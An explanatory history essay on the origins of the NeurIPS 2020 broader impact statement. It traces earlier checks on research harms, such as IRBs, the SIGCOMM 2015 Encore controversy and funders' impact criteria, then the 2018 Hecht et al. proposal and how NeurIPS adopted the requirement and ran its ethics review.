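# The Origins of the NeurIPS 2020 Broader Impact Statement

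## How computing conferences review papers, and earlier checks on research harms

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest conferences in machine learning, began to require every submitted paper to include a "broader impact statement" discussing the ethical aspects of the work and its possible consequences for society, good and bad. The idea went back to 2018, when Brent Hecht and eleven co-authors proposed that peer reviewers in computing insist on such a discussion. Conference reviewers hold a lot of power in computing, and the bodies that already weighed the effects of research had little to do with most of the field. This helps explain the choice of peer review, which was an unusual place to raise a question about society.

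### Why conferences matter so much in computing

Computing researchers build their reputations at conferences, while researchers in most other sciences build theirs in journals. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the Computing Research Association (CRA), describes peer-reviewed conferences as the field's primary place of publication, with acceptance rates that can fall below 20%. Between 2012 and 2016, 63% of original computer science research appeared in conference proceedings and 37% in journals, according to *Why are proceedings so important in computer science?*, a post by the publisher Springer Nature.

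Computer scientists have long published at conferences, for practical reasons. In a 1999 CRA memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, three senior computer scientists pointed out that a conference paper reached print in about seven months, while a journal article took one to two years. A conference paper also got four or five reviews, compared with two or three at a journal, and its authors presented the work to their peers. They added that theorists often went on to publish a longer journal version. Papers in top venues often make a real difference to a researcher's career, according to *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process*, a report on reviewing at another leading machine learning conference. A large part of the field therefore has to take notice when a top conference changes its submission rules.

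### From submission to the camera-ready version

Each year a few researchers serve as program chairs. They run the reviewing and write the rules, which they publish in a call for papers. They cannot read every paper, so there is a hierarchy below them. According to NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020), each senior area chair oversaw around seven area chairs, each area chair handled around 20 papers, and each reviewer had four to six. Reviewers and area chairs did not know who had written the papers.

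The 2020 timetable ran from early June to late September. Area chairs first chose papers for "desk rejection", or rejection without full review, and senior area chairs checked their choices. Reviewers then had under three weeks to write their reviews. Authors had a week to respond, after which the reviewers and the area chair discussed the paper for a week and a half. The area chair proposed a decision and explained it in a "meta-review", and senior area chairs and program chairs decided the final list. Authors whose papers were accepted could then revise them in response to the reviews and submit the camera-ready version, the final text for publication.

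Some conferences can still withhold acceptance at this last stage. At SIGCOMM 2015, a prestigious computer networking conference, a committee member called a shepherd could work with the authors after the decision, and the paper was not accepted until the shepherd was satisfied, according to SIGCOMM's *Paper Submission Requirements* (2015).

NeurIPS reviews papers quickly and on a large scale, so any task its program chairs add to a reviewer's job is repeated thousands of times. The conference received 9,467 full submissions in 2020, 38% more than the year before, and accepted 1,903 of them, about one in five, according to Synced's *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (2020). To find enough reviewers, the organisers required authors to agree to review if asked. Some 2,400 of the 7,800 reviewers had papers of their own under review, Synced (2020) reported that August.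 By 2025 submissions had grown to 21,575, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

### What reviewers judged

The year before the new requirement, reviewers assessed papers on four criteria, which NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2019) define through short questions. Quality covered technical soundness, support for the claims from theory or experiment, and honesty about weaknesses. Clarity meant that an expert could follow the paper and, ideally, reproduce its results. Originality covered new tasks, new methods and new combinations of known ones. Significance depended on whether the results were important and whether other researchers or practitioners were likely to use them. Reviewers also gave an overall score from 1 to 10 and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

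Significance is the criterion closest to a paper's effects, but it measures how widely the work is used. If a paper described a much better way to recognise faces in a crowd and police forces everywhere adopted it, the paper would score very highly on significance, whatever the police did with the method. None of the fourteen items on the review form covered who might be harmed.

This was not unique to NeurIPS. The 1999 CRA memo quotes the computer scientist Fred Brooks on what counts as a contribution in a field that studies things people have made. Brooks argued that anyone can make something new, so "one must show that the creation is better." The memo's examples of "better" include solving a problem in less time, solving a larger class of problems and using fewer resources, so reviewers trained in this tradition learn to ask whether a creation works.

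### Institutional review boards

The best established check on research harms was the institutional review board (IRB), a committee, usually at a university, that vets research on human subjects before it starts. Researchers describe the project, the risks to participants and how they will reduce those risks. In the United States, a regulation known as the Common Rule requires institutions that receive federal money to put such research through an IRB.

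Whether a board reviews a study depends on whether the study involves human subjects. Narayanan and Zevenbergen report in *No Encore for Encore?* that the Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains data by intervening or interacting, or obtains identifiable private information. Much computing research involves no such person. Even when it does, the Common Rule directs boards to leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. If volunteers come into a laboratory to have their faces photographed, the board will consider their privacy and consent, but not what a government might later do with a system trained on the photographs.

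IRBs are criticized even in the fields where they are well established. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021), which compares the NeurIPS requirement with its predecessors, cites complaints about bureaucracy and, more worryingly, evidence that outcomes vary widely from board to board. Even so, surveys suggest that people generally see the boards as useful and necessary. IRBs were historically rare in computer science but have become more common as the field has moved closer to psychology and neuroscience.

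### The SIGCOMM 2015 censorship paper

Because so much computing research escaped review by the boards, some parts of the field began to use their conferences as a second check. Several networking conferences asked for IRB approval of work involving users or their data, and also reserved the right to judge the ethics themselves. According to Prunkl and colleagues, they rarely rejected papers on ethical grounds. The most difficult case for this arrangement came in 2015.

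*Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) presented a way to measure internet censorship around the world without recruiting volunteers. The owner of an ordinary website adds a line of code to a page. When somebody visits the page, the code makes their browser try to fetch something, such as a small image, from a different site that a government might be blocking, and report whether the attempt worked. If attempts keep failing in one country but succeed elsewhere, the likely reason is a filter. In seven months the system collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including China and Iran. The visitors had not agreed to take part, and most presumably never knew that their browsers had been used.

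Burnett and Feamster consulted their IRBs more than once. Informal discussions at Georgia Tech led to the conclusion that the project was not human subjects research. In March 2014 the system began testing more than 300 web addresses on real users' browsers, but by May the researchers had ethical doubts and cut the list to a few sites. When reviewers at another conference were sceptical, the researchers asked Georgia Tech's board for a formal review, and it declined. SIGCOMM's program chairs then asked for an opinion from Princeton, Feamster's new employer, whose board agreed that the project was not human subjects research. The published paper reports tests of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter only, on the grounds that browsers contact those sites all the time anyway.

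SIGCOMM had a new ethics rule that year requiring authors to attest that their work met their own institutions' ethical standards. The program committee, 49 networking researchers with 242 submissions to consider, argued heatedly over the Encore paper. Narayanan and Zevenbergen list the committee's objections. Encore's requests, unlike advertisers' tracking requests, do not even notionally reflect what a user set out to do. People who appear to visit banned sites might suffer for it in countries without due process. Most users who live under censorship would probably refuse to take part if asked.

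Burnett and Feamster replied that getting consent on this scale was impractical because it would mean explaining in dozens of languages how web browsers work. They also argued that asking for consent could increase the risk to users, because a user who has agreed to take part can no longer plausibly deny having meant to visit the site. Narayanan and Zevenbergen doubted this second argument because plausible deniability may not protect anyone where there are no fair trials.

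The committee accepted the paper and printed a statement above the abstract. In it, the committee praised the technical work, called the paper controversial and declined to endorse either the technique or the experiments. It blamed the dispute largely on the lack of widely accepted rules for research of this kind. It said it would have rejected the paper without review if the authors had not consulted their IRBs, but that the boards "did not flag the research as unethical." This was true, but the boards had found that the project lay outside their remit, so the conference was relying on an ethics review that nobody had carried out.

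Leaving such judgments to program committees has some advantages. Their members understand the technology, and because membership changes each year, ideas about good practice can spread. But Narayanan and Zevenbergen thought the drawbacks were serious. Committees seldom include anyone trained in ethics, and because they disband after each conference, they have no institutional memory of past decisions. They also see the work only when it is finished, so they cannot prevent harm done while carrying it out.

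SIGCOMM's later *Submission Instructions* (2024) go further and require every paper to include a statement about ethical issues, even if it is one sentence saying there are none. The committee now evaluates ethical soundness independently of any IRB. The concerns the instructions list are still mostly about how researchers treat people and data during the work.

### Funders and "broader impacts"

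Funders consider the longer-term effects of research. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) judges grant applications on two criteria, "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts". The second covers how the research might benefit society. UK Research and Innovation and the European Commission's Horizon 2020 programme have also asked applicants about impact. These questions apply to all research, whether or not it involves human subjects.

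They are, however, mainly questions about benefits. In *Merit Review Under Review*, Richards describes broader impacts as the idea that research should have positive effects beyond advancing knowledge. An applicant competing for money who is asked how the project will help society has little reason to mention possible harms. This emphasis has lasted. The National Science Board (2025), which sets the NSF's policy, recommended pursuing a change in the criterion's name to "Societal Benefits".

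Funders have not found broader impacts easy to judge either. NSF staff assess such claims for a living, under a criterion that is decades old. In survey results that the National Science Board (2026) presented, 96% of staff said it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but little more than half said the same of broader impacts. About 61% gave intellectual merit more weight.

One British experiment did ask applicants about harm. Owen and Goldberg (2010), in *Responsible Innovation*, studied a call for nanoscience that could help capture and use carbon dioxide. The call came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the largest public funder of basic innovation research in the UK. Applicants had to submit a "risk register" listing the potential effects of their work on the environment, health and society, along with any ethical concerns. They had to estimate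 the level of risk for each effect and say how uncertain they were. According to an EPSRC workshop summary (2010), peer reviewers read the register and the funding panel treated it as a secondary criterion.

Applicants mostly listed safety risks in their own laboratories, such as the danger to researchers of making and handling nanoparticles. They knew how to identify and manage these risks. They named few effects on the wider environment and no future effects on society, although the form had asked for both. Prunkl and colleagues report that applicants said in interviews that they had no guidance on which impact assessment methods to use or how to use them, and felt "out of their depth".

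Some proposals did better. The applicants had brought in people from outside engineering and nanoscience, and planned to look for effects as the research went along instead of trying to predict everything at the start. Delegates at the workshop thought the approach was promising but agreed that it should apply to a whole research programme, not a single project, and that other funding bodies should take part. This was only one call in one field, so it cannot show how scientists in general would respond, but some applicants left the question about society blank even though they were asked directly and had a grant at stake.

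### What the earlier checks left out

Prunkl and colleagues compare the three kinds of check on four points:

| Check | Research covered | Effects considered | Harms or benefits | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional review boards | Research on human subjects | Direct effects of the study | Both | Before the study |
| Networking conferences | Varies; mostly work with users or their data | Direct effects of the study | Both | After the study |
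| Funders | All fields | Direct and downstream | Mainly benefits | Before the study |

Earlier checks for harm covered harm from doing the research, while questions about later uses were mostly about benefits. The EPSRC pilot did address harm from later uses, but only for a single nanoscience funding call, and before applicants had any results to reason from.

A typical machine learning paper could avoid all of these checks. One example is a paper on a new method for generating realistic images of people, developed using photographs already available online. An IRB might well decide that the work involved no human subjects, as two boards did with Encore. The paper would never be submitted to a networking conference. A funder might have asked about the work's benefits some years earlier, but not if the authors worked at a company that paid for its own research, such as Google, which had more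 papers at NeurIPS 2020 than any other institution.

The timing of review matters less for NeurIPS papers than it did for Encore. A review at the end of a project comes too late to protect people whom the experiment has already put at risk, but it comes before most downstream harm, which happens when other people use the published method. By the time of review, authors also know what they have built. Every paper already had to go through reviewers who could reject it, but they had no instructions to ask what it might be used for.

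## The 2018 proposal by Hecht and colleagues

On 29 March 2018, twelve computing researchers published a blog post, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox et al., 2018), proposing that reviewers start to ask this question. They described the idea as a small change to peer review. It was meant for all of computing, not just machine learning, and for grant proposals as well as papers.

### The Future of Computing Academy

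The post came from the Future of Computing Academy (FCA), a group of early-career researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major professional society for computing. The ACM's president announced the academy in a column in the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, and expected most members to be in their twenties or early thirties when they applied. Members would elect their own leaders and start new projects for the ACM. According to cfaed's *Prof. Castrillon* (2017), a notice from a research centre in Dresden, more than 300 people applied to join the first class and about 45 were accepted. ROC HCI's *Hoque an inaugural member of Future of Computing Academy* adds that the members came from 19 countries.

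Hecht and colleagues first met in San Francisco on 25 June 2017. Many of those present agreed that computer science had to do more about its harmful effects, according to the University of Bremen, where co-author Johannes Schöning was a professor. The idea of using peer review emerged in discussions over the next several months.

Brent Hecht, then an assistant professor at Northwestern University, was the academy's first chair. Hecht was already studying the side effects of useful technology. Hecht's curriculum vitae lists a 2017 paper on catastrophic accidents involving satellite navigation and another on the hidden drawbacks of route-planning software.

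The post belonged to a series called "FCA Discussions" and was not ACM policy. A note at the end said that posts in the series were meant to start a conversation and were not final recommendations. Hecht and colleagues invited reviewers to try the idea on their assigned papers and report back. They put an archival version on the preprint server arXiv in December 2021, after NeurIPS had tried a version of the idea.

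### What the authors thought was wrong

Hecht and colleagues complained that computing researchers advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the harms. They compared this to a medical community that wrote only about the benefits of a treatment and ignored its side effects, however serious. They called the gap between the field's view of itself and its real effects "a serious and embarrassing intellectual lapse."

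Much of their evidence for the harms came from the news. The reference list includes reports on jobs that self-driving vehicles might eliminate, blockchains' energy use, low pay for online piecework, and a fitness app's map that revealed military sites. Several items were only days old when the post appeared. The post twice cites *New York Times* coverage, begun less than two weeks earlier, of how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained and used Facebook users' data.

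The evidence that computing papers omit possible harms is weaker. The reference list contains no survey of how often papers mention them, so the claim depends largely on Hecht and colleagues' knowledge of their own field. The claim is still believable, since reviewers did not ask about harms and authors with limited space had little reason to volunteer any.

Hecht and colleagues hypothesized that the change would force researchers to think harder about the negative effects of their work. They also expected it to encourage research and policy that reduced those effects, because other people can work on a problem once it has been described in print.

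### What reviewers would do

The main instruction fits in a sentence. Reviewers should require papers and proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative."

Under the proposal, an author who would normally write a paragraph about benefits would also describe possible harms, with citations as for any other claim in the paper. The author would then name technologies or policies that could reduce those harms. Reviewers would check whether the account was complete and well supported, and could reject the paper if it was not.

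In the post's examples, reviewers reject work for "inaccurately representing" its broader impacts, not for being harmful. Under that standard, a paper describing a dangerous method could pass, and even a fairly harmless paper could fail if its authors claimed benefits and hid an obvious downside. Reviewers already checked whether authors had been honest about a method's weaknesses, and Hecht and colleagues wanted them to check for the same honesty about its effects.

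One example is an imaginary paper that uses social media data to predict who will become ill. The paper would cite earlier diagnosis and treatment as benefits. Under the norms of 2018, it might also discuss the limits of its method, but almost certainly not the risks of tracking and sharing the personal data of large numbers of people. Insurers might use the predictions to decide whom to cover. The models might also work badly for people without computers or internet access, since few of them would appear in the data. Under the proposal, the paper would have to deal rigorously with privacy, security and discrimination to be accepted.

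Hecht and colleagues included researchers whose work is far from any application. They argued that cheap storage and fast graphics processors had encouraged companies to collect everything they could about their users and keep it indefinitely. In their view, researchers who improve storage or processors should therefore discuss the risk to privacy and suggest remedies, such as software that automates the duties in the European Union's data protection law. This is a much bigger demand than the one in the health example, because a faster processor has thousands of uses and its designers have no special knowledge of most of them. The same is true of a lot of machine learning research.

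### "Reasonable" impacts and the press

No author can discuss every possible effect, so Hecht and colleagues suggested media coverage as a first threshold for what counts as "reasonable". If journalists have already reported that a kind of technology causes some harm, an author who works on that technology should address it.

This gives the press an unusual role in peer review, since reporters who investigate a harm in effect add it to the list of harms that later authors have to discuss. The test is practical because a reviewer with no training in ethics or social science can search the news in a few minutes, and an author can hardly call a harm far-fetched once the press has reported it.

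But the press covers some technologies much more closely than others. A harm caused by Facebook will make headlines, while one caused by warehouse scheduling software may not, even if it affects a lot of people. News coverage also tends to come late. In February 2018, Reddit banned communities that shared pornographic "deepfakes", videos with one person's face placed on another's body. By then, researchers had spent several years publishing methods for generating realistic images. A rule based on news coverage would have applied to papers published after the scandal but not to most of those that made it possible. The test is useful as a minimum, but if reviewers treated it as the whole requirement, authors would only have to write about harms the press had already reported.

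### When the harm outweighs the good

Researchers who assess a project honestly will sometimes conclude that it is likely to do more harm than good. In this case, Hecht and colleagues treated grant proposals and papers differently.

Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals whose overall effect was likely to be negative. At the proposal stage, the work has not started, and the money is often public. Applicants would have to argue convincingly either that the project would do more good than harm, or that specified additional work would make it do so.

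They would still publish a paper of this kind. Its authors would have to disclose the harms, but showing convincingly that the benefits were greater was only "advisable (although not required)". Researchers would instead be accountable for having chosen the project.

Separating the two makes sense because refusing a grant may prevent the work, whereas rejecting a finished paper leaves the method in existence and may only hide its dangers from people who could prepare for them. The authors can usually post the paper online anyway. But it is hard to see how peer review could hold researchers accountable for their choice of project. Reviewers don't see authors' names, so they cannot hold anybody to account for a career spent on harmful projects. Colleagues, employers, readers and journalists would have to do that later.

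The split also means that a conference can use only part of the proposal. Conferences review only papers, so they can adopt the disclosure requirement but are not involved in the stage where Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to be toughest.

### The home-care robot proposal

The post's example of a grant proposal shows how the stricter test would work. A team asks a national funding agency, such as the US National Science Foundation, for money to develop robots to automate home care for older people and people with physical disabilities.

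Under the norms of 2018, the team would promise cheaper care and relief for workers from "repetitive" or "time-consuming" tasks. It would not mention that many of those workers could lose their jobs if the project succeeded. More than a million people worked in home health care in the United States alone, according to the post. Hecht and colleagues thought the omission especially serious in publicly funded research, because care workers' taxes may help pay for research that threatens their wages.

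Reviewers following the proposal would reject the application for misrepresenting its broader impacts. To fix it, the team would first have to discuss job losses rigorously. The figure of a million is only a starting point, because it counts everyone in the sector, not just those a robot could replace. A better estimate would have to consider which tasks the robot could do, how soon agencies could afford it, and whether they would use it to cut staff or to care for more people.

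The team would then have to show that the project was beneficial on balance, or explain what further work would make it so. It might argue that cheaper care would reach people who go without, and that this outweighed the lost jobs. Or it might design the robot to lift patients while a care worker did everything else, and add a labour economist to the project to study the effect on employment.

The second option is easier to abuse. A team could write that the government should retrain displaced workers, without any sign that the government intended to, and claim that the project would then be beneficial. The post required applicants to make a convincing argument, but robotics experts would have to decide whether an argument about the labour market was convincing. A funding agency can add an economist to the panel, but a conference with thousands of papers would find that much harder.

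### Four difficulties the authors foresaw

Hecht and colleagues expected four problems. Researchers cannot reliably predict the effects of their work, and people disagree about which effects are good. A change in the rules could unfairly burden some researchers while the field adjusted. Authors might also respond with boilerplate.

The limit to "reasonable" impacts partly solves the prediction problem, because authors do not have to foresee everything. It also helps answer the common objection that bad people can always do bad things with new technology and researchers cannot control them. Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student, made this argument in an interview for Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age*, a news report from August 2018. Zheng worked on re-identification, which follows a person from one camera's footage to another's. Axios named two uses for it. A paranoid government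 could watch its whole population, and a mother could find a child lost in an amusement park. Zheng may well have been right that researchers cannot prevent the first use, but they can still mention it. The objection is much stronger for general methods, such as a faster way to train any neural network, which have so many possible uses that a list would tell the reader very little.

Disagreement over values is less of a problem for papers than for grants. Reviewers who disagree about whether cheaper care matters more than jobs can still agree that a paper should mention both, whereas for a grant somebody has to decide which matters more. Even for papers, the reviewer must decide what counts as a harm and which omissions are bad enough for rejection. *Consequences, Schmonsequences!* (Sturdee, Lindley and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2018 reply in which Tapan Parikh made a similar point.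 Parikh asked how reviewers would handle fiercely contested ideological positions, and how to keep the process fair when reviewing is double-blind. Parikh also worried that reviewers would be more lenient with insiders. A reviewer who shares a field's assumptions may not notice that its usual benefits are debatable, and may be much harder on work from outside. Disclosure cannot remove this bias, but it does let readers see the disagreement.

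The transition would certainly have burdened some researchers more than others. Hecht and colleagues called automation proposals "particularly bad offenders", so researchers in that area would have had far more to explain than researchers in the theory of sorting algorithms. Somebody ten years into a career in robotics cannot easily change subject. Publishing net-harmful papers reduces the burden, because finished work is not wasted. But the suggestion that individual reviewers should start straight away made the problem worse. Two similar papers could go to the same conference with the same omissions, and only the one whose reviewer had read the post would be criticized for them. An author who volunteered a harm might also look worse than a rival who did not. A conference rule announced in advance and applied to everyone would avoid both problems, which is a good argument for leaving the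 matter to program chairs rather than individual reviewers.

Boilerplate is the hardest of the four to prevent. The proposal relies on requiring rigour and citations, so that reviewers can reject a vague paragraph. That works only if reviewers can tell a good account from a bad one and are willing to reject a technically strong paper over it. There is some reason to doubt this, since applicants to the British nanoscience funding call left out future effects on society. Citations would not help much either, because once one paper on automation has a decent paragraph about job losses, with references, later papers can copy it.

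### The reaction in 2018 and 2019

The post received a lot of attention for a discussion piece from a new organisation. *Nature* published Elizabeth Gibney's interview with Hecht, and Hecht's CV also lists coverage in *The New Yorker*. Axios called the proposal the highest-profile effort in a wider push for computer scientists to consider the social effects of their work before publishing it.

Several researchers told Axios that the issue had become pressing because of worry about advances in artificial intelligence and technology's role in the 2016 US election. Jack Clark, then strategy and communications director at the AI company OpenAI, thought that researchers had to win back public trust by showing that they were aware of their work's effects. Joseph Redmon, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, considered it morally lazy to ignore those effects. Redmon had recently added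 a note to a paper on a computer-vision algorithm, urging researchers at least to consider the harm their work might do. No reviewer had required the note. A conversation at a conference had prompted it, with a member of the military who was excited about using the algorithm to analyse drone footage.

Others were hostile. Axios described a long and combative thread about the proposal on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and quoted one comment: "Engineers are not philosophers and should not be placed in this role." The commenter added that engineers lacked the tools for it. Most computer scientists were indeed not trained for this role, but that is a better reason to give them guidance than to leave them alone. The home-care example requires some knowledge of the labour market, which engineers can look up or get from a colleague, and little philosophy.

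Williams and Gilbert (2019) shared the proposal's aims but made a more searching criticism of it. In *Cyborg perspectives on computing research reform*, they doubted that most researchers knew enough about history and activist movements to recognise important harms to marginalised people. They drew on feminist theory and disability studies, particularly the idea of "situated knowledges", which holds that what people can see depends on their position in society. They used case studies to show how this idea could inform the analysis of research ethics.

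Suppose a team builds a headset to teach autistic children to read facial expressions. The team may write a careful paragraph about data privacy and the cost of the device but never consider that some autistic adults object to the aim of training children to seem less autistic. Reviewers with the same background would probably approve the paragraph. The news test would not help much, because groups with little power often struggle to get their complaints into the news.

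This weakens the proposal's central assumption that researchers already know about the harms, or could easily find out, and leave them out because nobody asks. That is plausible for job losses and privacy. But when researchers do not recognise a harm, requiring them to write about harms produces a confident account that omits the most important part. The criticism suggests that authors need to talk to the people affected and that conferences need reviewers from outside their usual pool, not that authors should write nothing. Both would be substantial changes to peer review.

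In 2018 the National Science Foundation awarded Hecht $49,999 for a workshop on confronting and reducing the negative broader impacts of computing. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an AI safety report on how research might reduce the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival, quotes the post at length and with approval.

Sturdee and colleagues remembered the proposal as well received and much discussed. Two of them belonged to the FCA, one as its chair, and their summary is generous given the Hacker News thread. They also wrote that the proposal had not yet affected the most prestigious publications, overlooking NeurIPS 2020. But their explanation for the slow uptake, that nobody knew how to follow the proposal well, is convincing. Authors had no training in thinking about harms, and many were short of space. Program committees had not settled even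 basic questions, such as whether authors should discuss harms in a named section of the published paper or only in their exchanges with reviewers.

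## How NeurIPS 2020 adopted and applied the requirement

In February 2020, NeurIPS announced that every paper would need a section on its broader impact. This settled where authors should discuss harms, but other questions took longer to resolve, including whether reviewers would see the section.

### From carbon footprints to broader impact

The conference had first considered a narrower disclosure. The technology news site VentureBeat (2020) reported that organisers at a 2019 town hall suggested authors might have to state their model's carbon footprint the following year, perhaps using an online calculator. The 2020 rules did not mention carbon. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, called the concern extremely important but pointed out that many NeurIPS papers are conceptual and need little computing power.

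A carbon figure would have been easier to check than a broader impact statement. Two teams that trained the same model on the same hardware should report roughly the same figure, but they could write very different accounts of how people might use the model. Littman acknowledged that the norms for these statements were "not yet well established" and expected them to develop over several conferences.

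The four program chairs were Hsuan-Tien Lin of National Taiwan University, Maria-Florina Balcan of Carnegie Mellon University, Raia Hadsell of DeepMind and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato of Facebook AI Research (NeurIPS, 2020). The organisers, quoted by Prunkl and colleagues, said they added the new section because machine learning was having a growing effect on society, so researchers had to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful products.

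The organisers of a NeurIPS (2020) workshop on research ethics said more bluntly that the new rules arose from growing concern about harmful research, including research that NeurIPS itself had published.

### The debt to the 2018 proposal

In an FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) recommended the proposal by Hecht and colleagues "for additional motivation and general guidance". Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos wrote in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) that the requirement "mirrored" the proposal. The news site Quartz wrote that Hecht had "helped lay the groundwork" for impact statements. Hecht also wrote advice for NeurIPS authors and spoke at the 2020 workshop on a panel with the conference's ethics advisor.

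The wording is also similar, but the phrase "broader impact" is weak evidence on its own because the National Science Foundation had used it for decades. The request for both positive and negative effects is better evidence, since funders asked mainly about benefits.

This evidence shows that the organisers knew the proposal and approved of it, but not that it prompted the rule. The FAQ was revised over time, most recently in October 2020, and neither it nor Quartz's article explains how the chairs arrived at the idea. The proposal very probably influenced them, but the carbon suggestion shows that people at NeurIPS were already thinking about making authors disclose the negative effects of their work. Hecht and colleagues may have given that idea its final form rather than originated it.

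### Two clauses in the call for papers

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) contained two provisions on ethics, several paragraphs apart. One, in a list of changes to the reviewing process, required authors to give "a balanced perspective" by including a statement of their work's potential broader impact, covering "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". They were to discuss both good and bad outcomes.

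The chairs also stated at the end of the evaluation criteria that "a submission may be rejected for ethical considerations", regardless of its scientific quality. They gave two examples: work that introduces or worsens unfair bias through its methods, data or uses, and work with "a primary purpose of harm or injury".

The call included both provisions by 24 February, when Ofer (2020) quoted them on the discussion forum LessWrong in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. Ofer noted that they had not appeared in earlier years.

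Suppose a paper describes a system for screening job applicants that scores women lower than equally qualified men. The first clause would require the authors to write about the bias, while the second would allow the conference to reject the paper however well they did so.

The second clause's harm criterion covered few papers, because hardly any machine learning paper has injury as its primary purpose. A face recognition method that a police force might abuse would not qualify, for example. The bias criterion was broader, since a great many datasets could reinforce some unfair bias and the call set no threshold for how much was too much.

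### Early reactions

Roger Grosse, a faculty member at the Vector Institute in Toronto, complained to fellow researchers that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues". Grosse suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors publish statements about their own broader impact instead. The suggestion has some merit, because large companies deploy the technology and can afford to hire people who study its effects. But a sponsor's statement would not cover a university paper whose method any company could use.

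Joseph Redmon, who had voluntarily added a note about harm to a paper two years earlier, replied that he had since given up computer vision research because he worried about such harm. He also said that almost no facial recognition research would get published if people took its broader impact seriously. A disclosure rule alone would not have this effect, because authors could describe the dangers frankly and still publish. The conference would have to use its power to reject papers, or more researchers would have to give up such work, as Redmon had. Hecht hoped for something like the second, and told Quartz that having to present work with negative impacts "over and over again" would affect what people decided to work on.

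Deborah Raji, a fellow at New York University's AI Now Institute, called the rules a step in the right direction. Raji told VentureBeat that companies put research into products so quickly that authors had to think about its uses early. Raji also suggested that the rules might be a response to questionable papers from the previous year, such as one on a comment-generating algorithm that could spread misinformation. Raji called leaving such questions to ethics specialists "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher", and thought computer scientists were "freaking out a little bit" because nobody had taught them a vocabulary for the subject.

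### How the organisers clarified the rule

In February, Littman told VentureBeat that the statements would appear only in camera-ready versions, to protect double-blind review. This reason better fits another new requirement, the disclosure of funding and competing interests. Such disclosures could easily reveal who had written a paper, while a paragraph about the risks of face recognition usually would not. In the NeurIPS FAQ, the organisers later asked authors to include the broader impact section in the version for review and to add funding details only after acceptance.

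This was a bigger change than it looks. Under the February plan, reviewers would never have seen the statements, so NeurIPS would have adopted a proposal about peer review without its peer review component.

The FAQ also introduced an opt-out. Authors whose work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application, could write that a discussion of broader impact was not applicable. This was an understandable retreat from the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, who had wanted even the designers of faster processors to discuss privacy. The opt-out also fitted badly with the call for papers, in which the chairs wanted papers on algorithms to illustrate at least how the algorithm might eventually lead to an application, since an author who had done that could hardly claim to foresee no application.

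Finally, the organisers ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its broader impact section. Reviewers would check whether the section was adequate but rate the paper on the usual criteria. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought that this conflicted with the clause on ethical rejection and invited confusion. The two rules are compatible, because the conference could still reject a paper for what its authors had done, but the distinction is easy to miss. The call for papers allowed rejection solely on ethical grounds, and the chairs used this power four times, yet Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) state in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that NeurIPS could not do this in 2020.

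Authors were also confused. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted papers. Of those who had submitted, almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would decide whether a statement was adequate, and more than 75% believed that the statements did not count at all. The sample was small and recruited through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but majorities this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

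### A flagged paper's route through review

The 2020 review form had two questions about ethics. Reviewers said whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work (yes, no or only partially) and whether the submission itself raised ethical concerns, explaining why if it did. NeurIPS told them to keep their overall rating independent of these concerns, so a reviewer could give a paper 8 out of 10 and still flag it.

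A flagged paper went to ethics review only if the area chair shared the concern and the technical reviews were strong. This spared the ethics reviewers from assessing papers that would be rejected anyway. It also meant that authors whose papers were weak but worrying got no expert advice on ethics before submitting them elsewhere.

Papers that met both conditions went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in fields such as AI policy and fairness. Iason Gabriel of DeepMind chaired the process. The original reviewers, the area chair, the senior area chair and the program chairs then all helped assess any paper that the conference might reject on ethical grounds.

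Thirteen papers reached this stage, according to the program chairs' report, which the computer scientist Jessica Hullman quotes at length in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020). The chairs rejected four and accepted seven conditionally, so they presumably accepted the other two outright. Some of the seven needed a thorough revision of the broader impact section, with a clearer account of risks and remedies. Others needed changes to the research, such as removing a problematic dataset. The area chair had to check the camera-ready version before acceptance became final, much as a shepherd did at SIGCOMM.

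The chairs considered the ethics review a success and were very happy with the quality of the assessments, but it reached only about one submission in 730. Results from the following year suggest that this was because reviewers seldom noticed serious ethical problems, not because such problems were rare. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers in 2021, when every flagged paper went to ethics reviewers whatever its technical merit. In an experiment that year, two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The organisers later searched the submissions for keywords and found more papers that reviewers should have flagged.

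NeurIPS reviewers were flagging papers for ethical concerns for the first time in 2020, so which papers were among the thirteen sent to ethics reviewers probably depended a good deal on who happened to review each submission.

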